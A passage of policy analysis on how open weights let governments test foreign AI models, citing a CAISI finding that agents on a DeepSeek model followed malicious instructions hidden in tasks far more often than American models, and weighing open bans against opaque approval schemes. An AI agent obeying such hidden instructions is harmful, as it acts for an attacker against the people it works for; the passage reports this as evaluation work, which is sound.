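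Open weights make it easier for a government to test foreign and domestic models alike, because it can download a foreign model and test it without the developer's help. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025. It found that AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Such results are useful to a bank choosing a model from any country, provided that CAISI publishes results from the same test for American models.

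A government may also distrust a foreign model for reasons that no test would reveal, such as a hidden fault or pressure from the developer's own government. In their August letter on access to AI models, a group of American senators named censorship, espionage and theft of intellectual property among the risks of relying on Chinese systems. The House chairs proposed to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban of that kind addresses such risks openly. If officials used an approval scheme for the same purpose, buyers could not tell whether a model had failed a test or been rejected because of its country of origin.
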